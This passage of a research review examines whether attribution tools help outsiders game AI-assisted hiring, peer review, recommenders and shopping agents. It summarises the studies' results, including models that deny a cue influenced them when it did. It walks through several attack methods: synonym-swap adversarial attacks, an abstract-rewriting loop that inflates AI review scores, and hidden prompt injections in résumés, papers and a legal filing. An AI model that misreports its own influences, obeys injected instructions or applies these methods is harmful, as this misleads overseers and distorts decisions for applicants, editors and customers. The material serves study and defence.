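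How often cues backfired depended heavily on the model. Without reasoning, 73% of GPT-5.2's significant effects on BBQ and 75% on triage went the wrong way, while DeepSeek's almost never did. The rumour and the survey result backfired most often. On triage, cues that opposed a model's existing preference backfired twice as often as cues that supported it (26.1% against 13.1%). Blandfort and colleagues found that when a cue backfired on triage, the model's reasoning often included explicit concerns about fairness or discrimination. This may be why cues about values hardly ever backfired. It also suggests that a neutral-sounding change to a product description would backfire less often than a plea to favour one nationality, but the study did not test product descriptions or résumés.

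Knowing a model's usual answer was also little help in predicting which direction of pressure would affect it more. In about 40% of the triage and BBQ conditions where a model showed no detectable preference, it still responded more strongly to pressure in one direction than in the other. The strength of the original preference explained at most 17% of the variation in this imbalance. On BBQ, models with stronger preferences were easier to push away from them, but on triage they were easier to push further toward them.

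Asking a model whether a cue affected its choice does not replace testing the cue's effect. For a sample of the trials, the researchers asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence its choice and whether it had succeeded. In 78% of significant backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had any effect. Most of these denials came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek had few backfires, but in 92% of those on triage it acknowledged that the cue had affected its choice.

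### How well the tools find the right words

More basically, the tool must identify the words that mattered, which researchers call faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a particular kind of change to the input. The scores must predict the observed effects of those changes within a stated margin of error, and the changed inputs must resemble what the model saw in training. By this definition, gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure the effects of tiny changes, while people make larger ones. Methods that blank out words fail the second because a prompt full of gaps is unlike the text the model learned from. Under this definition, a method can also be faithful for deletions but not for substitutions.

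In practice it is hard to know which words in a prompt mattered, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, built prompts where they did know. They hid a sentence containing an invented password in a long irrelevant text, asked the model for the password, and checked that it answered correctly. A good method should give all the credit to the password sentence, the question and the general instructions. The researchers tested seven existing methods and one of their own, ABO, which looks for tokens that make the answer more likely when the model's attention to them is increased. The table shows the percentage of credit that went to these parts with the model Mistral 7B.

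| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for every token | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Size of the gradient | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| TokenSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 15.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| AT2 (learned from the model's attention) | 20.4 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 45.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

At 10,000 tokens, the existing methods in the table gave more than 90% of the credit to text unrelated to the answer. Much of the misplaced credit went to punctuation and common words such as "the". A screening prompt with a long résumé could easily run to a few thousand tokens, and the methods already did poorly at that length.

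But the percentages make the rankings look worse than they are. Small errors on thousands of irrelevant tokens add up, even though a relevant token can still rank above most of them. AT2 gave the relevant parts of the longest prompt almost eight times the credit that an equal split would have given them. In another test, Zhang, Wang and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked 90% of tokens from long prompts and asked questions about the text. Qwen3 14B answered 56.0% correctly with AT2's ranking, compared with 3.6% without a ranking.

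They also tested edits directly. In 5,000 neutral prompts, they replaced the top-ranked token with the word "negative" and measured how often Mistral continued in a negative tone. The proportion rose from 53.6% to 69.3% with AT2, 80.2% with TokenSHAP and 89.7% with ABO. A flawed ranking can therefore lead to an effective edit. It is less clear how much the ranking contributed, because the comparison does not include replacing a randomly chosen token, which might have had a similar effect. The differences between methods suggest that position mattered to some extent.

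AT2 had beaten TokenSHAP at finding the password with this model, but it was worse at choosing which word to replace. In a third test, which blanked out words that triggered toxic text, AT2 did better again, reducing the average toxicity score from 0.53 to 0.28, while TokenSHAP reduced it to 0.41. The method that was better at locating relevant text was therefore not better at every kind of edit.

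Tests of faithfulness also have problems. A common one removes words at random, but is more likely to keep words that a method scores highly, and measures how little the model's output changes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method could do well by giving high scores to many words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and beat six of the seven real methods, which kept between 8 and 62.

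Huang and Chan then made every method keep the same number of words. Random scores now came last on both models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but most methods beat them only when more than half the words remained. When they removed the highly scored words instead, three of eight methods did worse than random scores on one model, and two did worse on the other. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order or the models need more context to do the task. Rezaee and colleagues add that removing an influential sentence may change little, because the model can write something plausible from what it learned in training.

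Real errors are harder to analyse than planted passwords. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. To explain why a model had written a wrong token instead of a right one, they had to find the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the answer back on track. They found a suitable pair for 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the test. This was a strict standard, and attribution might still reveal something about the rest. Even among the suitable cases, they found attribution informative only for some.

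### Who loses more when attribution is unreliable

Someone who uses a poor attribution to bias a decision will often choose the wrong words. This offers limited protection, because a manipulator can test each edit and keep only those that raise the score. Testing shows whether an edit works for that prompt and model, even if the attribution that suggested it was poor. Blandfort and colleagues point out that a manipulator could even exploit appeals that backfire. If a model reliably resists a certain kind of appeal, the manipulator might succeed by using it to argue for the option they don't want.

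An auditor can also test edits directly, and one edit may be enough to expose a fault. If changing only the name on a résumé moves its score well beyond the usual variation between runs, the auditor has found a problem without using attribution. Showing that a system has no such fault is much harder. A Shapley value near zero doesn't prove it, because opposite effects can cancel out in the average. Direct testing avoids this cancellation, but the auditor has to test many possible edits.

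Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many. For a single numerical feature, the chance of detecting that a model responds to it is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

In this formula, n is the number of queries, ε is the smallest response worth detecting, δ is the range of values to test, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε at 0.01, δ at 0.05 and L at 1, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting a response. If ten features might act together, a 90% chance takes roughly 20,000 queries. The formula doesn't apply directly to prompts because words don't form a smooth numerical scale, but the number of combinations grows just as quickly.

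Unreliable attribution therefore hurts an auditor who wants to clear a system more than a manipulator who needs one edit that works. But the auditor can have the advantage if it has better access to the system. An employer can test its own model with its own template, while most applicants have to test a substitute and hope that the result holds for the real system. The flight question shows that it may not hold when an edit has only a small effect.

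### What carries over to new prompts

It is safest to generalise from large differences in substance. On the flight questions where one option was plainly better, all four models chose it every time, even though most of the credit went to other words. An applicant who adds a relevant qualification, real or invented, probably has a better chance of seeing the same benefit elsewhere than one who changes "built" to "developed".

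Effects measured across many wordings are the next most dependable. The cues in the direction-flipped audit kept their influence when Blandfort and colleagues rephrased them, and irrelevant sentences with similar grammar did not explain the results. By contrast, an attribution profile of one question describes only that question, as Mohammadi acknowledges.

A pattern is also a better guide to what to change if it appears in more than one task. Reasoning increased the influence of few-shot examples by 223% on triage and 251% on BBQ. The models often treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. Reasoning did not strengthen emotional appeals or statements of the user's preference on either task. Overall, though, it made models less sensitive to cues on triage but made three of the four pairs of models more sensitive on BBQ. A company that switched on reasoning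 to protect its screening system from outside pressure could make the system more dependent on the examples in its own template.

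## Does attribution help outsiders more than trial and error does?

A content supplier who can test edits does not need attribution. An applicant, for example, could reword a sentence at random, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. Attribution helps only if it finds a working edit in fewer tests, or finds one that random testing would miss. In experiments on older models it often did, though usually by a small margin. A 2026 study raised AI peer-review scores without using attribution.

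### How a ranking saves tests

Suppose a résumé opens with a 40-word summary, and a thesaurus offers ten alternatives for each word. The applicant takes the words in random order and tries all ten alternatives for each. If an edit would work at k of the 40 words, the average number of tests needed to find one is

10 × 41 / (k + 1)

The applicant could instead rank the words first by deleting each one once, which takes 40 tests. Trying the alternatives for the top-ranked word takes ten more.

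| Words at which an edit would work | Tests in random order | Tests with a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 50 |
| 4 | 82 | 50 |
| 9 | 41 | 50 |

The ranking saves many tests when only one word matters. When nine do, random testing takes fewer tests on average. The last column also assumes that the ranking always puts a useful word first, which real attribution methods often fail to do.

Long documents favour attribution only if useful words are rare. In a 400-word résumé with one useful word, random testing takes about 2,000 tests and ranking takes 410. But if the number of useful words grows with the text, so that the résumé has ten, random testing takes about 365 tests and ranking loses its advantage.

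### Ranked edits against random ones

The cleanest measurements come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), Yoo, Morris and colleagues replaced words with synonyms until a classifier changed its answer. They tested the 2018 language model BERT and an older type of network on predicting whether a review was positive or whether one sentence followed from another. The attacker could see the classifier's probabilities. One version of the attack edited words in order of their leave-one-out effect, and another edited them in random order.

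The ranking made little difference in most cases. It changed the success rate by less than two percentage points in nine of 15 combinations of classifier, text and source of synonyms, and the changes across all 15 ranged from −0.6 to +19.6 points. The largest gain came on long Yelp reviews, where the ranked attack fooled BERT 91.9% of the time and the random one 72.3%. On pairs of short sentences, with a different source of synonyms, the ranked attack succeeded 18.5% of the time and the random one 18.3%, but the ranked attack needed 22 queries per success, compared with five for the random one.

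The ranking also reduced the number of changes. On the same Yelp reviews, the ranked attack altered 5.1% of the words and the random attack 7.5%. Making fewer changes probably contributed to the ranked attack's higher success rate, because the test limited how far the text could differ from the original and useless edits used up part of that limit. Fewer changes would also help someone who wants the edits to go unnoticed, even if both methods succeeded equally often.

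A more thorough search, which compared edits at every word before each change, fooled BERT on 95.6% of the Yelp reviews but needed 19,810 queries per success, compared with 364 for the ranked attack. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend ranking when time is short or the text is long. When very few queries were allowed, however, random order did better because the ranked attack used its first queries on deletions.

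### When only the final answer is visible

Deleting one word rarely turns a rejection into an acceptance, so leave-one-out reveals little to someone who sees only the final answer. In *LimeAttack*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this with LIME, which fits a simple equation to many altered versions of a text. They masked several words at a time, recorded which versions changed the classifier's answer, and used the equation to rank the words. They then replaced words with synonyms, starting with the highest-ranked.

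The LimeAttack paper compared its method with four existing attacks that also could use only the model's answer. The existing attacks begin by replacing words at random until the answer changes, then try to undo unnecessary changes. Every attack was limited to 100 queries per text and could change at most 10% of the words. The table shows how often each attack changed BERT's answer.

| Task | LimeAttack | Best of the four others |
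|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 29.2% | 27.0% |
| Short film-review sentences | 27.8% | 26.1% |
| News topics | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| Topics of online questions | 37.4% | 36.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29.1% | 28.3% |

LimeAttack came first in all 15 comparisons in the main experiments, which included two older classifiers, but by only 0.3 to 2.8 points. The attacks also differ in ways other than their use of attribution, so a better test is to choose the words at random and keep the rest of LimeAttack the same. With up to 1,000 queries, this reduced the success rate from 39.3% to 30.1% on film reviews and from 36.5% to 32.1% on the shorter sentences. The random version also changed slightly more words.

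This advantage depended on the attacker not seeing any scores. When Zhu and colleagues made the classifier's probabilities visible, LIME had no significant advantage over deleting one word at a time. The two methods had almost the same success on all three classifiers, and deletion led to slightly fewer changes. Deletion is itself the simplest kind of attribution, and it was enough when scores were visible. Even when only the answer was visible, replacing LIME with Shapley values, a more elaborate method, made no difference at 100 queries and raised the success rate by less than two points at 2,000.

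These classifiers are now mainly of historical interest. Zhu and colleagues also tried LimeAttack on what were then leading language models, using 100 film reviews and up to 100 queries per review. It changed GPT-3's answer for 61% of the reviews and that of the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT for 25%. They did not repeat the random-choice test on these models, so it is unclear how much LIME contributed to these results.

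Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, also used LIME to choose which words to replace, but their evidence is much weaker. For their main test, they took a single text of three short phrases about a company's poor finances and changed one word at a time to produce 12 variants. Eleven of these fooled BERT, four fooled a related model called Funnel, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT. Twelve variants of one text cannot establish a success rate, and the test cannot show that LIME helped because it did not include a comparison with randomly chosen words.

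### Where to put new text

Attribution has made a larger difference to attacks that insert text. *CheatAgent* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attacks recommender systems that describe a user's past choices in a prompt and ask a language model what the user will want next. It masks each part of the prompt in turn to measure how much the prediction worsens. A second language model then writes up to three words or items to insert next to the most influential parts and improves its suggestions using the recommender's responses.

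The researchers tested the choice of both text and place. The table shows how much each combination reduced the system's hit rate, which is how often its top five recommendations included the item the user chose next.

| Inserted text | Place | Films | Music | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Random | 7.9% | −2.3% | 1.7% |
| Random | Most influential | 18.1% | 27.3% | 11.4% |
| Written by a model | Random | 36.9% | 52.3% | 11.4% |
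| Written by a model | Most influential | 71.0% | 70.5% | 30.7% |

With well-chosen text, targeting the most influential places almost doubled the damage on films and nearly tripled it on shopping. This is the largest benefit from attribution in any of these experiments. On films and music, however, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of place. Model-written text in random places did about twice as much damage as random text in the most influential places.

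A seller would find it hard to use this result. The attack inserts text into the template and the user's history, which sellers do not control, and it requires the probability that the system assigns to the correct item. It is also designed only to make recommendations worse, which is easier than promoting a particular product because many different errors would spoil a recommendation but only one outcome benefits the seller.

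Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of *CheatAgent* in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, arguing that real attackers can't see or edit the system's prompt. Their attack assumes that both the prompt and the model are secret. It uses public records of users' choices and a limited number of queries to infer a prompt that behaves like the real one, and trains a substitute model to imitate the system. The attacker then rewrites the product's text to resemble that of popular products, and adds invented purchase histories from fake accounts. The attack never measures the influence of individual words. Zhao and colleagues report that it increased the exposure of unpopular products more than competing methods did.

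Someone with a model's weights can use gradients to choose what text to add as well as where to add it. Xing, Li and colleagues (*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, 2025) did this with four open models that ranked products from their descriptions. They added 30 tokens to one product's description, chosen to raise its rank and still read naturally. The product's average rank varied from 2.4 to 5.3 across the models and three product categories, compared with about 5.5 for an average product with no added text.

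Access to gradients did not guarantee success. An earlier gradient-based method averaged between 5.6 and 6.9, worse than 5.5, in all twelve combinations of model and category. Its original tests had always put the target product last in the list, but Xing and colleagues shuffled the order. Gradient methods can also produce conspicuous text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that gradient-guided word swaps tend to read as nonsense, while swaps suggested by a language model trained to fill in missing words are much more readable and can still succeed.

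### Rewriting abstracts without attribution

Papers are much longer than film reviews, so an author who wants a better AI review has more reason to find out where edits matter. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model to review the original paper, found passages whose wording overlapped with the review, and edited only those. This takes one review instead of a separate test for each word, but it finds text that the model repeated, which may not be the text that determined the score.

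The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1, with five kinds of edit, including typing errors, synonyms and changes of style. The attacks took 25 to 69 queries on average and succeeded on 71% to 92% of papers. An attack counted as a success if it raised the total of eight scores, for qualities such as originality and clarity, by at least one point, which is a low threshold. If the model's scores vary from run to run, choosing the best of several dozen scored versions can also produce a higher score by luck. The main results include no edits in randomly chosen passages, so it is unclear from them whether using the shortcut to choose passages helped.

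Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, made no attempt to find the important passages. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of a paper's tokens. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model writes four new versions of the abstract.
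2. An AI reviewer reviews the paper six times with each version.
3. The version with the highest average rating replaces the current abstract if it beats it.
4. The process repeats, for five rounds in total.

Most searches therefore tried only 20 abstracts. The researchers compared three ways of rewriting. One preserved the meaning exactly, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and the third exaggerated the paper's contribution. In one variant, the model could also see earlier versions with their ratings and look for features that had done well. The ratings give the model some information about what matters, but they don't measure the effect of any particular phrase.

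The main test covered 80 papers that conferences had rejected, 40 written by human researchers for the machine-learning conference ICLR and 40 written by AI systems. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini reviewed the papers and rated each from 1 to 10. Li and colleagues compared eight reviews done with the original abstract in place to eight done with the new one.

About 38% of papers received a statistically significant increase in score under the best of the three rewriting strategies. Among those papers, scores rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. Testing three strategies at a 5% significance threshold would produce such an increase by chance in at most about 15% of papers, so most of the effect is probably real. More than 60% of papers had a higher average score after rewriting, but that figure is less informative because random variation would raise many averages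 slightly. Optimising an abstract took about five minutes and cost about $1.

Writing a new abstract from a summary worked best. The gains do not seem to come from smoother prose, since these abstracts were slightly less fluent by a standard measure. A better abstract might help a reviewer understand the work, but should not make the methods more sound. Yet the ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than the rating for presentation, although the papers' experiments had not changed.

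Spending more on the search can increase its effect. Li and colleagues spent about 17 times as much on one paper for which the ordinary search had not produced a significant rise. The rating rose by about one point beyond the half point gained with the smaller budget. This was a single selected paper, so it shows only that a larger search can sometimes help.

#### Longer papers and editors' decisions

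The method was less successful on 20 papers published in *Nature Communications*. Using only the summary-based strategy, it significantly raised Gemini's ratings for four papers, by an average of 0.66 points, and GPT's rating for one, by a full point. A test with a 5% threshold would produce about one significant result in 20 by chance.

Li and colleagues suggest that length is the reason. The journal papers were about twice as long as the conference papers, and the abstract was only about 1.5% of the text. But the journal papers had also already been accepted, and the main test had shown that papers with better initial ratings were harder to improve. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

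The researchers warn that inflated AI reviews could lead editors to accept papers they would otherwise reject. They did not test this with editors or estimate how often it would happen, and the effect could be large or small, judging by their results. In one example, the rating rose from 3, a clear rejection, to 6, just above the acceptance threshold. The reviews also agreed more with each other after most kinds of rewriting, which could make an editor more confident in them.

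However, the papers whose ratings were easiest to raise were often the furthest from acceptance. Among papers initially rated below 4, more than half received a significant rise, averaging at least 1.25 points. That would take a typical paper from 3 to a little over 4, still below the threshold. Papers closer to the threshold needed a smaller rise, but fewer than 30% of them received a significant one, which averaged about 0.75 points. The effect on decisions would also depend on how much weight an editor gave the AI review relative to human reviews.

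### Edits found on one model and used on another

An outsider who can't query the real system has to find edits using a substitute and hope they also work on the real one. Li and colleagues tested whether their abstracts transferred in this way by changing either the reviewing model or its instructions. They tried larger models from the same companies, models from the other company, a review prompt with almost no guidance and one with much more. Success rates generally fell, but when an abstract did work, the increase was about as large as before. The size of the increase depended mainly on the new reviewer, with Gemini giving larger increases than GPT whichever the researchers had used to find the abstract.

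An author therefore doesn't need to know exactly which AI a reviewer will use. Li and colleagues regard these results as roughly a lower limit, because they did not try to find abstracts that work on several models. Searching against a mixture of models and prompts would probably help the abstracts transfer better.

Small word changes can transfer too, though less evenly. The edits that LimeAttack found using BERT reduced the accuracy of two older classifiers from about 80% to about 58%. When Zhu and colleagues gave ChatGPT 20 edited reviews from each attack they compared, LimeAttack's edits changed four answers. Two attacks that did not use LIME also changed four, and the other two changed two. There is no sign in this tiny sample that attribution makes an edit more likely to transfer.

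Attribution may not help outsiders more than trial and error, because it finds the words that matter to one model with one prompt, and a different model may depend on different words. Chiramal and Soh saw this when 11 of their 12 variants fooled BERT and none fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A rewritten abstract changes many features at once, so it may be more likely to contain something that another model also favours.

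### When attribution is worth having

Attribution should improve most on trial and error when queries are scarce, the feedback is only a yes or no, and a long document has few places worth editing. It should also help someone who can change only a few words. It should add little when the system returns a detailed score, queries are plentiful, and the writer can rewrite a whole passage.

The abstracts fall into the second group. Each test cost less than a cent on average, so even if attribution had removed three quarters of the tests, it would have saved an author about 75 cents. Language models also let each test change more of the text. The 2020 attacks tried one synonym at a time and had to find the right word, while rewriting an abstract with a language model changes almost every sentence at once. If many different rewordings would raise the score, knowing the best place to start helps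 little.

A job applicant who hears only "no" after submitting a résumé seems to be in the first group. But the applicant can't easily get an attribution for the employer's system, because measuring one also takes queries. LimeAttack used up to 100 queries per text, and an applicant may get one answer per job. On a substitute model, the applicant can run as many tests as they like and see every score, but this makes trial and error easy too. The main obstacle is then whether the edit will transfer to the employer's system, and attribution does little to help with that.

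If an employer or auditor published a ranking of the phrases that matter in the real system, however, an applicant could use it without running any queries, including the 40 deletions in the résumé example. Even a moderately accurate ranking would beat random testing in most cases.

A good ranking would save the most tests in long documents, but the tools are least accurate there, as the test with a hidden password showed. Ranking whole paragraphs instead of words would reduce the number of tests, but the writer would still have to work out what to change in each paragraph.

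No published experiment seems to directly compare attribution-guided edits with random ones on current language models making decisions such as hiring or peer review. The closest may be *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), which compares guided and random style changes in answers graded by a language model. It chooses the guided changes with a bandit algorithm, which tries different kinds of change and gradually favours those that have raised the score. This is a more efficient form of trial and error, and it doesn't measure which parts of the original text matter.

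A fair comparison would give the same rewriting model the same documents and the same total number of queries, including any used for attribution. The model would edit the highest-ranked passages in one condition, edit randomly chosen passages in another, and rewrite freely in a third. Researchers would then score the results with fresh reviews, so that a lucky score during the search did not count as a success. Running the comparison once with full scores and once with only pass-or-fail results would show whether LimeAttack's main finding still holds. Li and colleagues have in effect run only the third condition, so their results show that outsiders can manage without attribution, but not how much better they could do with it.

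## Where are AI-assisted decisions already being gamed, and do people notice?

Job applicants, researchers and at least one litigant have already tried to influence AI-assisted decisions, mostly with text that human readers can't see. No known case shows that anyone used attribution tools to do this. That is only weak evidence that nobody does, because people discovered these attempts by finding the hidden text, and wording chosen with attribution tools doesn't have to be hidden.

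### Hidden text in résumés

The largest study of real attempts to game AI-assisted decisions, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. The researchers looked for text that software can extract from a PDF but a person can't see on the page, such as white letters on a white background. A language model then judged whether the text was a deliberate attempt to influence screening, and flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

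| | Applicant-matching product | Employers' applicant tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged for hidden text | 1.19% | 0.91% |
| Of those: skills, experience and similar content | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| Of those: instructions to the AI | 9.5% | 4.3% |

These percentages imply that about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions. Duke University's news article *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* applies the 1% figure to "hidden instructions", which overstates their frequency more than tenfold. Most of the other applicants who hid text hid lists of skills, and some hid requirements copied from the job advertisement.

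Applicants hid keywords in résumés before language models were used for screening. In the tracking-system data, 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés contained hidden text between 2019 and 2023, and Zhang and colleagues think the early cases targeted conventional keyword searches. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025, although the researchers write in their abstract that the practice has become more prevalent over the past one to two years. In the applicant-matching product, the estimated number of résumés with hidden text still grew, because the total number of résumés grew faster than the rate fell.

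The true rate could be slightly below the 1% figure or well above it. The researchers estimated from hand-checked samples that 86% of flagged résumés were genuine attempts. They also checked 100 unflagged résumés and found no hidden text, but with a sample that small, up to about 3% of unflagged résumés could still contain it.

The study doesn't show whether the hidden text helped anyone, because the data did not include hiring decisions. It does give some evidence of how sophisticated applicants are. All the instructions Zhang and colleagues found were readable, and many were very simple. They found none of the machine-optimised text that researchers have used to attack models in laboratories, and that often looks meaningless to people. But they only examined hidden text, so they could not have found an applicant who used attribution to reword a visible sentence.

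### Papers and court filings

In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* that contained a hidden instruction to AI reviewers, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). Its authors confirmed that they had added the instruction to a revised version of the manuscript, Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports. They had put it in the data-availability statement in white, one-point type. Taylor & Francis said the paper had breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

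The journal had published the paper with the instruction in it. Taylor & Francis investigated after Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, raised the issue publicly. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found another hidden instruction in a preprint, a paper posted before journal publication. Its authors had put the instruction in a figure, in tiny text that matched the graph's colour. Brown found it by searching the file for a word common in such instructions. The instruction was not in the later journal version.

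Nobody knows how common this is in papers. Tomorrow's Publisher cites two counts of earlier discoveries, one of 17 preprints and one of 18 manuscripts, but neither comes from checking a representative sample.

It is also unclear whether any of these instructions changed a publication decision. For that to happen, a reviewer would have to give the paper to an AI, the AI would have to obey the instructions, and the reviewer would have to rely on the result. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AIs obey. In simulated medical peer reviews published in *JAMA Network Open*, hidden instructions raised the scores from all three AI systems tested. In some conditions, they raised recommendations to accept from none to almost all, according to Tomorrow's Publisher.

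Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, found much smaller effects in about 40,000 trials of AI grading. Hidden instructions made a negligible difference to most leading models. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception when a wordy instruction appeared at the beginning or in the middle of a longer paper, and the older GPT-4o mini was highly susceptible. Hidden instructions may become less useful as reviewers switch to newer models. But a model that ignores them still has to respond to the paper's wording, and changing the wording was enough to raise scores in the abstract-rewriting experiments.

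A plaintiff in Connecticut tried something similar, hiding an instruction in a legal filing that told an AI to take their side. Security specialist Bruce Schneier drew attention to the case in August in *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026). According to news coverage that readers quoted under his post, the judge rejected the idea that it might have been a joke, banned the plaintiff from filing electronic documents and required printed copies. Printing removes invisible text but doesn't affect visible wording.

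### What shopping agents respond to

A shopping agent is an AI system that chooses or buys products for a customer. The evidence here comes from a simulation, so it shows what sellers could gain, not what they are already doing. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop with eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. Each page showed eight competing products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, labels, price, rating and number of reviews, and asked three 2025 models to choose a product for a typical customer.

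The table shows how often a model would choose a product after each change, if it would otherwise choose it 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

With the "Overall Pick" label, a seller could raise a product's price by 65% to 138%, depending on the model, without losing sales. The models' choices also depended on a product's position on the page, which gives the customer no information about the product. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in one of the two middle places of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 chose products in the first column more often, and Gemini chose those in the last two. Telling the models to ignore position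 made little difference, and position still strongly affected their choices when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page.

Sellers don't control most of this, because the shop sets positions and labels. They do write the descriptions, so Allouah and colleagues tested those separately. The researchers gave a second model a picture of the page and each product's share of purchases, and asked it to improve one product's description without inventing features. They ran 200 purchases before the change and 200 after.

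Rewritten product descriptions significantly increased purchases in six of 24 combinations of product type and shopping model, where chance would produce about one. Averaged over all product types, the gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points depending on the shopping model, and the largest gain was 23.6 points, for an iPhone cover. These gains took one rewrite per product and no measurement of which words mattered. However, the model that rewrote the descriptions had data on how often the agents had bought each competing product, which a real seller might not have.

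A seller's knowledge of an agent can also go out of date. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top row. Attribution results can go out of date in the same way.

### Where tailoring becomes deception

The penalties in these cases were all for concealment. Taylor & Francis retracted a paper with a hidden instruction, and the Connecticut judge restricted a litigant who had hidden one. Guidelines in South Korea now also ban hidden prompts, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). These penalties and rules would not affect an applicant who used attribution to find that "Docker" raises a score, and then truthfully and visibly added it to a résumé.

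Text can be hidden without being false. An applicant may really have the skills in a hidden list, but the recruiter can't question a claim they can't see. If an applicant invents a qualification in plain view, an interviewer can at least ask about it. It is easier to prove that text is hidden than that it is false, because a checker only has to compare the file with the visible page, whereas checking whether a claim is true requires information from outside the document.

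Some researchers defend hidden instructions as a way to expose reviewers who use AI without permission. Zhicheng Lin, in a commentary described by Tomorrow's Publisher, replies that instructions consistently asking for praise look more like attempts to influence the review. An author who only wanted to catch these reviewers could use an instruction that didn't affect the verdict.

Visible and truthful wording can still distort a decision. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested subtle self-promotional text that added no new qualifications. It reliably improved an applicant's ranking when the résumés were of similar quality and few applicants used it. The advantage shrank rapidly as more applicants did the same, but an applicant who doesn't add such text when others do may fall behind.

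Applicants can influence the model without intending to. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference that is independent of the candidate's quality. Two equally qualified people could therefore receive different scores because they used different writing assistants, even though neither was dishonest.

Rewording a product description can also help the customer choose, for example by mentioning a useful feature for the first time. Repeating the same facts in words that make the agent more likely to pick the product only helps the seller. The experiment by Allouah and colleagues ruled out invented features but did not separate these two kinds of edit. A practical test is whether the new text gives a careful human reader a reason to change their mind, which swapping "built" for "developed" usually doesn't.

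### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Human review is supposed to catch cases where the AI has responded to the wrong thing. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. It also describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people received advice from a racially biased AI.

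*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each decision, the participant had four minutes to read five résumés and select three candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were white men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good work histories. The fifth candidate was unqualified. Participants first chose without AI advice, then with recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or extremely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés, and also tested the same bias in reverse.

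A participant who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often participants chose mostly white candidates for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
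| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

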